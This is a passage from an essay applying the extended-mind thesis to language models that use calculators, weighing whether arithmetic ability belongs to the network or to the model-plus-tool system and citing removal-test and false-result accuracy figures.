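The criterion of automatic acceptance creates a further difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that language models' output is too unreliable to accept without checking, so a careful user consults the model and doesn't treat it as an extension of the mind. Similarly, a model that accepts every result from its calculator meets the criterion but passes on false results. To check them, it needs some arithmetic of its own.

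A defender of the whole-system view could answer that Inga would also make mistakes if someone secretly altered her memories, and nobody would conclude that her memory was never part of her mind. This is a fair defence, but anyone who uses it can no longer claim that the system is robust.

#### What the model has learned

The reply to the whole-system view is that the model itself has learned nothing about carrying. This is literally true in the linked pair, because none of the primary model's weights changed. A model trained to write calculator calls has learned something useful, but it would learn the same thing if the calculator followed Kripke's quus instead of addition, because writing "68 + 57" doesn't depend on what the program does with it.

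Critics of the extended mind make the related point that two things can be closely connected without one being part of the other. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the failure to make this distinction as the coupling/constitution fallacy. However well a model works with a calculator, it doesn't follow that the calculator's method belongs to the model.

This reply is convincing about what a repair did to the weights, but it doesn't show that the combined system can't add. The engineer with a spreadsheet may have forgotten long division, but the bridge calculations are still correct. When a developer attaches a calculator and says "our model can now do arithmetic", the claim is true of the product but may be false of the network.

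### When the tool is missing or misused

The two views lead to different expectations when something goes wrong.

| Situation | Whole-system view | View that only the model counts |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator is missing | The system has lost a part, so failure is no evidence about the intact system | Accuracy returns to the model's unaided level |
| The calculator returns a false result | The system goes wrong, much as a person with a false memory does | The model can notice only if its own arithmetic is good enough |
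| The model doesn't call | The system has failed to use one of its parts | The answer is as good as the model's unaided arithmetic |
| The model sends the wrong expression | The system has made an arithmetical mistake | The model has made an arithmetical mistake |

Neither view fully predicts the result of the removal test on the linked pair. If only the model mattered, accuracy should have returned to 37.7 per cent, but it fell to 29.2. *Hallucinating with AI* describes a later version of the extended mind theory that fits better. In this version, a tool needn't copy anything the brain does, and removing it changes the process that joins person and tool. But because the model's weights are frozen, an engineer can still undo the change by disconnecting the interface, which is harder to do with a person.

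To reject a calculator's false result, a model sometimes needs to be able to do the arithmetic itself, but that ability isn't enough. GPT-5.4-nano could do 94 per cent of the calculations and still accepted most of the false answers. A developer who wants a safe system has to test both whether the model can do the arithmetic and whether it relies on that arithmetic when the calculator is wrong. They can't infer either from a high score with a working calculator.

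A model's unaided arithmetic matters most when its tools are likely to fail. A company whose model always runs with a code interpreter loses little by ignoring it. But if the connection sometimes drops, customers will get answers the model worked out unaided, and its score with tools doesn't predict how accurate those will be. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 27B both squared long numbers perfectly with a calculator, but without one GPT-5.5 got 81 per cent right and Gemma got 1 per cent.

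The views agree about cases where the model writes the wrong expression. When the model sends 605 + 238 to the calculator and reports that the shop had 843 eggs, the calculator has added correctly, but the model has chosen the wrong calculation. Neither a better calculator nor more practice with carrying would correct that mistake.
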